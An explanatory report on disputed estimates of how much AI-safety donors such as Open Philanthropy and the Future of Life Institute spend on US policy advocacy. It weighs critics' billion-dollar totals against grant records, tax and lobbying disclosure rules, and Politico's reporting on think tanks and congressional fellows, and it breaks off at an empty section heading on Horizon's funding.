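# Disputed estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety policy advocacy

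## Who gives the money, and what counts as policy advocacy

Since 2023, critics, reporters and funders have published estimates of how much donors worried about an AI catastrophe spend to shape government policy, mostly in Washington. The figures run from about $3 million, for one cohort of a fellowship programme, to more than $1 billion, the upper end of the totals compiled by Nirit Weiss-Blatt and other critics. Most of the gap arises because the estimators counted different things.

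AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from doing very great harm, including causing human extinction. Many of the people who fund it come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a pledge to give at least a tenth of one's income to the most effective charities. By September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Trump administration officials were attacking EA by name, so any figure for its donors' spending in Washington is now politically contentious.

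### The donors

The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Its co-founders, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who helped start Facebook, supply most of its money. They give through Good Ventures, a foundation that has no staff of its own and has given away more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. The two organisations have generally listed the same grants in their separate public databases, so adding the lists together would count a lot of money twice.

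When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. That total covers every cause it supports, including global health, farm animals and housing reform, so it doesn't show how much went to AI. The announcement also said that donors other than Good Ventures supplied more than $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, up to the date of the announcement. Coefficient Giving's grants are therefore increasingly distinct from Moskovitz and Tuna's.

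Several legal entities pay Open Philanthropy's grants. Its *Governance* page listed the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (accounts at a public charity, from which the donor recommends gifts), a public charity called Open Philanthropy Advisors, and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose tax status allows unlimited lobbying. A search of Good Ventures' tax returns alone will miss any grants paid through the others.

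The remaining donors are smaller. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators recommend how to divide his money among applicants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn helped found, makes grants and runs campaigns. Most of its endowment came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. Longview Philanthropy, based in London, advises wealthy donors and manages pooled funds. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, opened in February 2022 and had shut down by the end of that year, after his exchange collapsed.

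### What an estimate can include

A total based on a broad definition of the field can include much more than policy advocacy. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff include all the actors and organisations that try to reduce extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". Policy work is one of many activities in that sector, and much of the rest is technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, for example, has long received research money. Campos and Schiff recount that it began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the arrival of human-level AI and turned to the dangers in 2005. For years its grants paid for mathematical work on how to make an AI system pursue human goals. In 2024 MIRI shifted its main effort to persuading the public and governments, so an estimator who sorts grants by recipient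 without looking at dates will misclassify some of its money.

Field-building is spending on training, scholarships, careers and community to bring more people into a subject. Open Philanthropy funds the careers service 80,000 Hours, for example. Some of the people it advises go into government, but many more do not. Think-tank research is closer to policy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy as its main backer, publishes analysis for officials. Fellowships that place staff in government are closer still. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which gets much of its money from Open Philanthropy, pays technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

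Few people would dispute that public campaigns and lobbying count as policy advocacy. The Future of Life Institute, which both receives and makes donations, organised the March 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies Congress and is affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

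Election spending arrived later and on a larger scale. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action, whose network backs candidates who favour binding rules for AI developers. By the same account, AI-focused super PACs (committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections) had spent $72.3 million up to November 6, 2026, of which $44.4 million came from groups on the side of stricter rules. These sums come from official filings, but they still need sorting before they can be used to estimate spending by AI safety donors. The $44.4 million includes spending by groups with money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, whose complaint, as Gage describes it, is about who controls AI. Anthropic is a company with a direct commercial interest in the rules, so a count of philanthropy would normally leave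 it out.

The argument for a broad count is that donors often fund research and fellowships because they expect them to influence policy. A well-placed adviser may have more influence than a registered lobbyist, and a total limited to lobbying would leave the adviser out. The argument for a narrower count is that fellows work for the office that hosts them, often on subjects unrelated to the donor's concerns, and that a mathematician's grant would be just as useful to the donor without any legislation. An estimator has to choose whether to classify spending by the donor's intent, the recipient's work, or the legal category of that work. Intent is the hardest to check, and legal categories are the easiest, though the law defines them narrowly.

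### What US law makes visible

Lobbying is a legal category, but "policy advocacy" is not. The tax code has no single definition of lobbying, as the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) notes. Most think tanks and research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3), and for them lobbying means trying to influence legislation by approaching legislators and their staff or by urging the public to do so. Asking an agency to change a regulation generally doesn't count, nor does nonpartisan analysis of a bill, as long as the charity doesn't recommend that legislators pass or reject it. A think tank can therefore spend heavily on AI policy and truthfully report almost no lobbying.

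A charity may lobby as long as this is no "substantial part" of its activities, which the courts have never defined as a fixed percentage. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, that limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its purposes each year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $10 million a year may therefore spend $650,000 of it on lobbying. The limit reaches $1 million for a charity that spends $17 million, and is the same for one that spends $100 million. Congress set this ceiling in 1976 and did not tie it to inflation. A charity may spend only a quarter of its limit on appeals to the public. If it exceeds its limit, it pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption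 if it goes far over the limit across four years.

Private foundations such as Good Ventures face a stricter rule. They owe a 20 percent penalty tax on any lobbying expenditure, and a further 100 percent if they fail to correct it. They may still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as they do not earmark the grant for lobbying. Once the money is in the charity's general budget, outsiders cannot tell which donor's money paid for the lobbying.

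A social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) has no limit on lobbying, which may be its only activity if it serves the organisation's purpose. It may also take part in election campaigns as long as they are not its primary activity, whereas a 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates at all. However, donors to a 501(c)(4) generally get no charitable deduction.

Disclosure rules make money easier to trace from the donor than from the recipient. A private foundation's annual return, Form 990-PF, is public and lists its grants. Public charities and 501(c)(4)s also file public returns, which include figures for their lobbying, but their large donors' names are not public. Since 2020, most 501(c)(4)s have not had to give those names to the tax authorities either, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation.

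Lobbyists report under a separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which defines lobbying differently. It covers contact with federal agencies as well as Congress, so a meeting may count as lobbying under the Act even if it doesn't for tax purposes. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual audit by Congress's watchdog, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a paying client and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. An organisation with its own lobbyists need not register if it expects to spend no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and an outside firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less. These thresholds took effect in January 2025, according to the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*. The in-house threshold was previously $14,000.

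The quarterly reports list the client, the lobbyists, the general subject, the chambers and agencies the lobbyists approached, and the income or expenses. They do not list the client's donors, except affiliated organisations that contribute more than $5,000 in a quarter and actively help to plan or direct the lobbying. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of reports, which suggests that the reported sums are fairly reliable. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that should have registered but did not.

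Election money is the most visible kind, though disclosure is incomplete. According to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC's) *Registering as a Super PAC*, a super PAC may take contributions of any size but may not give to candidates or coordinate its messages with them, and it must register within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000. It must also report its donors to the FEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money may remain hidden. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the report can name the 501(c)(4) without naming its donors.

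Different rules apply to salaries for people working inside government. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow an employee from a university, a state government or a nonprofit that the agency has certified as eligible. The two sides agree whether the agency will pay all, some or none of the cost. Assignments can last up to two years, with a possible extension of two more, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance. The borrowed employee is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law and may not act on a matter in which their home organisation has a financial interest. This safeguard is weaker for an advocacy nonprofit than for a company selling a product, because the nonprofit may care a great deal about a rule without standing to gain money from it. The guidance also advises that whoever benefits most should pay the larger share of the cost, with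 exceptions for organisations that cannot afford it, so critics of donor-paid staff could fairly ask who benefits when a nonprofit pays the whole salary.

This law does not appear to cover the offices of members of Congress or their committees. The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* defines federal agencies to include executive agencies, the courts and a list of legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The definition also covers "similar agencies" but does not name members' or committees' offices. Fellows join congressional offices under each chamber's ethics rules.

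The House allows an outside body to pay a fellow if the programme is mainly of educational benefit to the fellow. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), the office should not assign the fellow duties that benefit the sponsor directly or indirectly. The manual gives the example of a scientist on a drug company's payroll, who may join the Science Committee's staff but may not work on legislation that directly benefits the company. It is much less clear how this applies to a sponsor whose interest is a policy outcome, and much of the argument over AI fellows is about that question. Under the manual, the sponsor should also be willing to confirm its role in writing. POGO, a watchdog group, and others urged the House to go further because House rules did not require fellows or offices to disclose who was paying.

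The Senate requires more disclosure under its Rule 41, as printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. The rule covers fellows and anyone else who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks while paid by an outside source. Their supervisor must report the source and amount of that pay to the Ethics Committee when the work starts, at the end of each quarter and when the work ends. The rule itself does not require the committee to publish these reports.

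### Pledged, granted, paid out and spent

Two people who agree on the definition and look at the same grant can still arrive at different sums, depending on whether they count money when it is pledged, granted, paid or spent. A funder sometimes pledges money before anyone has chosen the recipients. Coefficient Giving, for example, pledged to set aside $175 million in 2026 for projects that GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, would recommend. Money becomes a grant when the funder approves a sum for a named recipient. The funder may then pay it in instalments, and the recipient spends it later.

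Suppose a foundation announces in 2023 that it will put $10 million into AI policy. That November it approves a three-year, $6 million grant to a think tank, which it pays in equal installments at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The think tank hires slowly and spends $1 million in the first year, $2 million in the second and $3 million in the third.

| By the end of | Pledged | Granted | Paid out | Spent |
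|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $10 million | $6 million | $0 | $0 |
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| 2026 | $10 million | $6 million | $6 million | $6 million |

At the end of 2024, a critic could correctly say that the foundation had committed $10 million to AI policy, while the think tank could correctly say that it had spent $1 million. If 5 percent of that spending was lobbying, the narrowest figure, which counts only lobbying, would be $50,000, or 0.5 percent of the commitment.

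Public records mix these stages. Grant databases usually enter the whole sum of a three-year grant under the date of the award, which makes the first year look large and the next two look empty. Form 990-PF separates grants paid during the year from those approved for later payment, but a foundation's year need not be the calendar year. The Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2022 runs from July 2022 to June 2023. Some FTX Future Fund grantees never received all the money the fund had promised, and others returned what they had received to the bankruptcy estate, so a tally of the fund's announced grants includes money that nobody spent on AI.

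## The critics' totals: from half a billion dollars to more than a billion

The billion-dollar figure originated with Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She argues that fear of human extinction from AI became prominent because a few rich donors funded the organisations that promoted it. Officials and commentators have since used her totals, and larger ones, to make claims that go well beyond hers.

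### The case for top-down influence

Weiss-Blatt set out her argument in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. Two open letters drew heavy press coverage that year. The first, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a pause in AI training. The second, organised by the Center for AI Safety, ranked the danger of AI with that of pandemics and nuclear war. According to Weiss-Blatt, Open Philanthropy had supplied more than 90 percent of the Center's funds. People with the same fears then gained access to lawmakers. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, took part in a Senate forum on AI, and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture proposed a global "kill switch" to the House of Lords.

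People in the movement said they were succeeding. Robert Wiblin, director of research at 80,000 Hours, said that fears of extinction from AI had "largely won the public debate", and Tegmark celebrated that they were "going mainstream". Weiss-Blatt adds that the movement influenced President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's plans and the EU's AI Act. She thinks the size of the funding explains how a small subculture became so influential.

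Her case is strongest on the organisations' origins. A group that gets nine-tenths of its money from one funder would probably be much smaller without it, and might not exist. Her case is weaker on public attention, because she describes other causes in the same article. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Microsoft and Google rushed out rivals, and a *New York Times* columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, after which news outlets competed for alarming headlines. She also notes that many people who signed the pause letter didn't think AI threatened human existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks.

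Weiss-Blatt argued in a later Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, that AI had been EA's real priority from the start and that EA leaders used global poverty to attract recruits. She relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman and on old forum posts. In 2012, for example, William MacAskill wrote that for anyone who took the arguments about existential risk seriously, it "dwarfed" poverty relief in importance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA".

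If EA groups recruited people mainly to work on AI, an estimator has a reason to count their general community-building grants as AI spending. The posts are good evidence of what several prominent members believed and how they wanted to present it, but they are poor evidence that the movement's work on poverty was a front, since a great deal of money went to causes other than AI. Open Philanthropy alone had directed more than $4 billion by November 2025, about eight times Weiss-Blatt's first total for AI, which covers several funders, though the two figures cover different periods.

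### How the total grew

The first total came in December 2023, when Weiss-Blatt wrote that EA organisations had given $500 million to the "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy. The other donors she named were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund within EA. She took the amounts from the funders' websites and from two public collections of grant records, OpenBook and a donations list kept by Vipul Naik. She left out grants for nearer-term concerns such as jobs, privacy, fairness and disinformation.

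The $500 million therefore covers all work on catastrophic risks from AI, including technical research. Her article doesn't break the total down by funder, year or activity, so readers can't tell how much went to policy advocacy. The total is also based partly on announced grants, some of which the FTX Future Fund never paid in full.

Critics could also use the figure in arguments unrelated to lobbying. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, objected that the donors had chosen the wrong cause. He said the same money could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, which works out at $5,000 a life.

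Weiss-Blatt raised her estimate in a post on X, which is preserved in the online bookmark collection *Test Information Space*. She cited a second summary, of $883 million, without naming its compiler or listing the donors and years it covered. The additional $383 million could come from newer grants, more donors or a looser definition of the field. She wrote that both summaries had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, and added that sum to each.

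| Summary of grants | Future of Life Institute | Sum | Weiss-Blatt's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $665 million | $1.165 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $883 million | $665 million | $1.548 billion | $1.5 billion |

She rounded both sums down and described the total as "over $1 billion". The institute's money makes up 57 percent of the lower sum and 43 percent of the higher one, and without it neither reaches $1 billion.

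### The $665 million gift

Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, reported for Politico that Vitalik Buterin gave the institute the money in May 2021. He gave it in Shiba Inu, a volatile cryptocurrency, and had apparently been given the coins only days earlier. The institute, which had $2.4 million at the start of that year, valued the gift at €603 million in an EU transparency filing. Its spokesman, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the value ultimately came to $665.8 million.

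Weiss-Blatt's first article shows no sign that she knew of Buterin's gift. She wrote that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90 percent of the institute's funds. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page show contributions of about $13.5 million from 2014 through 2020 and $670.5 million in 2021 alone, so her percentage could be right only for the years before the gift.

The gift lost much of its value before the institute could spend it. The institute lost $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, according to the same filings. Its *2023 financial statement* shows a further $150.8 million in investment losses for 2022, part of it on assets it had not sold. The institute had owned so little before the gift that nearly all of these losses must have come from Buterin's money. They total about $274 million, or two-fifths of the value that Weiss-Blatt added to her totals.

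The institute's accounts for the following years, including the *2024 FLI Audited Financials* and the *Financial Statements* for 2025, show where the rest went.

| Year | Grants to other organisations | The institute's own programmes | All spending, including management |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $372.7 million | $5.1 million | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $6.1 million | $16.3 million |
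| 2024 | $7.3 million | $8.6 million | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $26.7 million | $17.6 million | $46.2 million |

Most of the $372.7 million for 2022 appears to have been a transfer of savings rather than a burst of grantmaking. Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets. One of these nonprofits was the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile, which lists grants from tax filings, includes $162.6 million to establish Lightcone. Kindora dates that grant to 2025, when the institute had far too little money to make it, but Siviq's summary of Lightcone's 2022 filing already shows revenue of $163.3 million.

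In 2025 Lightcone provided $45.2 million of the institute's $45.4 million in revenue. Anyone who added up Buterin's gift, the transfer to Lightcone and Lightcone's payments back to the institute would count some of the same dollars three times.

Excluding the 2022 grants, the institute spent about $102 million from 2021 through 2025. This is only a rough guide to how much of the gift has reached working projects, because some of the 2022 grants may have gone to outside groups, some later grants may have gone to related organisations, and Lightcone reported $10 million in expenses for 2022. If Weiss-Blatt had added the institute's spending through 2023, about $39 million, again excluding the 2022 grants, her two sums would have been roughly $539 million and $922 million.

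Even the money the institute has spent did not all go to AI policy. Kindora's list of grants includes $8.3 million in three payments to the Improve the News Foundation, $1.1 million for a biodiversity project and about $620,000 for research on the consequences of nuclear war. It also includes $1.5 million for an association working on safe and ethical AI, and $120,000 for The Future Society's advocacy around the EU AI Act. Bordelon reported that the institute spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023. That was about 1 percent of its spending for the year and less than a fifth of the $1 million annual limit Cumming cited.

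There is still a reasonable argument for Weiss-Blatt's addition. Her $500 million counts grants that donors awarded, whether or not the recipients had spent them. Buterin, like Open Philanthropy, gave money to an AI safety organisation, so a consistent count of donations would include his gift. The sum is then an estimate of what donors have given to organisations in the field, with each gift valued when it was made, rather than of what those organisations have spent on advocacy. According to the institute's *Finances* page, part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which is money invested to pay for an organisation's work over many years. Whatever remains in the endowment has not yet paid for any lobbying, advertising or research.

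The endowment still gives the institute an unusual capacity for future advocacy. Jaan Tallinn, a board member, said in November 2023 that he would concentrate on regulation and might help to hire lobbyists, because safety research would not be ready in time. The institute's spending on media and outreach has also grown, from about $1.9 million in 2024 (11 percent of $17 million, according to an earlier version of its *Finances* page) to $5.8 million in 2025. Influence does not always require much money, either. Bordelon reported that the institute's lobbyists helped to get rules into the EU's AI Act for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which many AI products are built.

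### "Propaganda money"

In November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks blamed a $1 billion campaign by EA billionaires for public distrust of AI and called the funding "propaganda money".

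According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt claimed that the donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk from AI. That description covers a university laboratory that tests AI systems as well as a group that runs advertisements. Sacks describes the whole sum, including Buterin's unspent endowment and the technical research that Open Philanthropy funds, as spending on public opinion.

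Weiss-Blatt also called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor, which fits her data on grants but not her lower billion-dollar sum. If that sum includes both the $500 million from all the EA funders and Buterin's $665 million, Buterin is the largest donor. In the higher version, Open Philanthropy could exceed him only if it gave more than three-quarters of the $883 million.

As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This comparison can't establish the cause of the difference, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and experience of technology. The results Sacks cited also do not show whether American opinion changed as the donors' spending rose.

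Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a prominent newsletter about EA, told Roytburg that most people who worry about AI are thinking of cheating, bias and job losses. If he is right, a campaign about extinction has not persuaded the public of its main message, though it could still have added to general unease. He also called the movement "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest. Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field contains hundreds of separate entities, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs. This fragmentation is a fair answer to the charge of a coordinated plot, but not to her point about concentrated funding, because hundreds of independent recipients can still depend on a handful of donors.

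Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but posed "unprecedented risks", and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. In the reply as Fortune printed it, the organization objected to being portrayed as a funder of doom stories but did not offer its own total.

Reporting on how the movement spent its money also fits badly with the idea of a long propaganda campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent "hundreds of millions" of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants aimed at elite institutions. The people they supported found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The movement only recently began paying for videos aimed at a mass audience. ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, and its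 founder, Andrea Miotti, spoke of a "massive awareness gap" among the public. This account supports Weiss-Blatt's description of a movement built from the top down, but makes Sacks's explanation of public opinion less likely, since most of the money went towards persuading and training a much smaller group of people.

### Larger totals in 2026

Later critics published bigger numbers by widening the count beyond AI. Pirate Wires (2026) republished an essay from the magazine Compact that put the amount deployed by six "EA-aligned grantmakers" in 2025 at $1.25 billion. The essay doesn't name the six or divide the sum by cause. Coefficient Giving is almost certainly one of them. It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which would be at least four-fifths of the total. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley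 $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as a major force in global public health and animal welfare, so the $1.25 billion very probably includes a lot of money unrelated to AI.

The essay reasonably presents its number as a measure of EA's wealth. The Pirate Wires figure appears to cover every field in one year, while Weiss-Blatt's totals cover only AI over about ten years, so comparing them would not show that annual spending on AI had grown to match a decade's total.

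The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported a much larger total in *The $43 Billion Machine*. It counted $5.9 billion that donors had already deployed and $37.8 billion that they had publicly committed, so about 86 percent of the total is money promised for the future. The donors included Anthropic's founders, board members, investors and employees as well as EA's large donors. The $5.9 billion can't plausibly be for AI advocacy alone, because Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion to all causes in its history.

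The group also counted more than $611 million in political giving. The *New York Post* used these figures to support a claim that "doomers have been spending a fortune". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the newspaper's treatment deceptive. An investor's donation to a candidate or a grant for malaria nets may have no connection with AI, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

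### Money on the other side

Critics who describe the donors' money as the force behind AI regulation also have to account for the money spent opposing it. Cumming told Bordelon in 2024 that the Future of Life Institute's efforts "pale in comparison" to the technology industry's campaign against regulation. Bordelon noted that Meta and IBM were among the companies working against strict safety rules. Neither Cumming nor Bordelon gave a figure for the industry's spending, so the comparison was hard to test at the time.

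The 2026 elections made both sides' spending easier to measure. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, documented more than $400 million in contributions from cryptocurrency and AI companies and their executives during the election cycle. Her total combines two industries and records what donors gave, which may be more than recipients have spent. It also isn't a total for opponents of regulation, because Anthropic, an AI company, has given to the side that wants stricter rules.

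On that side, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, 2026, including $20 million in the previous 10 days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This self-reported figure also measures money raised, not money spent.

By Gage's count, however, groups that favour stricter rules had outspent the other AI-focused groups through super PACs by November 6, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The balance varied from race to race. White found that two AI super PACs had spent nearly $10 million against each other before the primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Think Big, which OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz back through a network called Leading the Future, spent $6.3 million of that.

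By 2026, there was clearly money on both sides, although the supporters of stricter rules spent more through super PACs. This is a better answer to Sacks than to Weiss-Blatt, because her first total covers 2014 to 2023. A few donors could have dominated a small field in those years even if companies spent heavily to oppose it later.

The election sums also come from different sources than the grants in her tallies. Good Ventures' grants can't lawfully pay for election spending, because charities may not support or oppose candidates. Anthropic, which has given to Public First Action, is a company, so adding its money to a total for AI safety philanthropy would make the total larger but a worse measure of what the foundations had done.

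## Politico's reporting on think tanks and congressional fellows

Politico examined grants to Washington think tanks and the pay of fellows working in Congress and federal agencies, a narrower range of spending than the critics' totals cover. Brendan Bordelon's article of October 13, 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, gave amounts for individual grants, so readers can check most of them against the funder's records.

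Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate majority leader's work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity (the prevention of natural and man-made epidemics). So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to have a licence and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

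The fellows' work varied. Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom it later hired full-time, had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. The fellows from Heinrich's and Rounds's offices attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

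### The grants in the funder's records

Most of Bordelon's amounts are accurate. He reported "nearly $3 million" for the first group of fellows, and Open Philanthropy's page for the January 2022 award lists $2,869,940. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* likewise lists the $55 million that launched CSET, Georgetown's technology think tank, in 2019.

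Bordelon reported CSET's 2021 grant as $42 million, which matches CSET's announcement. CSET said the new money raised its total funding above $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy lists the grant as $38.92 million over three years, and neither organisation explains the $3.08 million difference. Bordelon also left out an $8 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to CSET in January 2021. That brings the three grants to $101.9 million, so his CSET total of $97 million was slightly too low.

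He wrote that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money, which is about right. The next donor CSET has announced, the Hewlett Foundation, committed $5 million over five years.

Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, $5.5 million in April 2023. Bordelon described the gift as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of the Open Philanthropy programme that made it. According to Open Philanthropy, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, used the gift to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Matheny was previously CSET's founding director.

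Bordelon reported a $10 million biosecurity gift to RAND, which Open Philanthropy lists as $14 million. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which compiles grants from tax filings, shows a $10 million payment by Good Ventures in 2023, so Bordelon's figure may be a first instalment or an earlier version of the grant. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month his article appeared.

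The grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, were much smaller. Bordelon gave no amounts, but mentioned a 2020 grant for the work of Paul Scharre, who later supported licensing advanced AI. This is probably the $116,744 grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* lists a 2021 grant of $101,187 for a working group on military AI.

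| Grant | Politico, October 2023 | Open Philanthropy's records |
|---|---|---|
| First group of fellows, 2022 | nearly $3 million | $2.87 million |
| CSET, 2019 | $55 million | $55 million |
| CSET, January 2021 | not mentioned | $8 million |
| CSET, later in 2021 | $42 million | $38.92 million |
| RAND, April 2023 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| RAND, biosecurity, 2023 | $10 million | $14 million |
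| RAND, October 2023 | not mentioned | $10.5 million |
| CNAS, 2020 and 2021 | no amount | $0.22 million |
| Total | about $115.5 million | about $135 million |

Three-quarters of the recorded total went to CSET, so any estimate of policy advocacy spending based on these grants depends on how CSET is classified. CSET does try to influence policy. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said in The Hoya's *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self fund through 2025* that "we've actually been impacting how things are going", and CSET's own announcement pointed to former staff at the National Security Council and in Congress. But CSET told Politico that it alone decides what to research and recommend, and that some of its researchers emphasise AI's present harms. It also covers emerging technology and national security in general, which is a much wider subject than AI catastrophe.

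RAND raises a similar problem, because its case shows that think-tank staff can do work very close to lobbying. In April 2023 its researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI, marked "not a RAND report", which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members. A RAND spokesperson told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on the institute's recommendations. The $5.5 million gift came in the same month, but that doesn't show it paid for Alstott's proposal, especially as Matheny assigned it to two new programmes.

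### From "tens of millions" to "hundreds of millions"

In October Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent "tens of millions of dollars" on AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks. This understated the amount, since his own figures for CSET and RAND add up to $112.5 million. On December 30, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* raised the amount to "hundreds of millions" and widened the list of recipients to include programmes that place staff in Congress and federal agencies. But the same article also said that the movement's funders had begun putting "tens of millions" into a Washington network concerned with AI and biotechnology.

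"Hundreds of millions" would normally mean at least $200 million. The grants in the table total $135 million, or $147 million with the $11.9 million that Horizon received in 2022. Excluding RAND's biosecurity gift reduces the $147 million total to $133 million. The two Politico articles also mention $16.5 million for a technical research centre at Berkeley and $5.2 million for the Center for AI Safety. Neither is a Washington think tank, and even with both included, the total would be below $170 million.

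The phrase "hundreds of millions" therefore depends on at least $50 million in grants that Politico did not list. These were most likely for biosecurity. The December article says that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics, had received "extensive funding" from Open Philanthropy, whose first grant to it was in 2016. "Hundreds of millions" is plausible for AI and biosecurity together, but the grants Politico named do not support it for AI alone.

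The December article goes further, describing the network of congressional and agency staff as "financed by hundreds of millions of EA dollars". Funding for the first group of fellows and Open Philanthropy's 2022 gifts to Horizon totaled $14.8 million, about 7 percent of $200 million. Open Philanthropy also paid for a few fellowships elsewhere, including $312,959 through the University of Maryland and $239,061 through Georgetown, according to Good Ventures and its page for the Georgetown grant, but these sums are too small to change the comparison. Most of the "hundreds of millions" went to think tanks.

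### Horizon's money and its fellows

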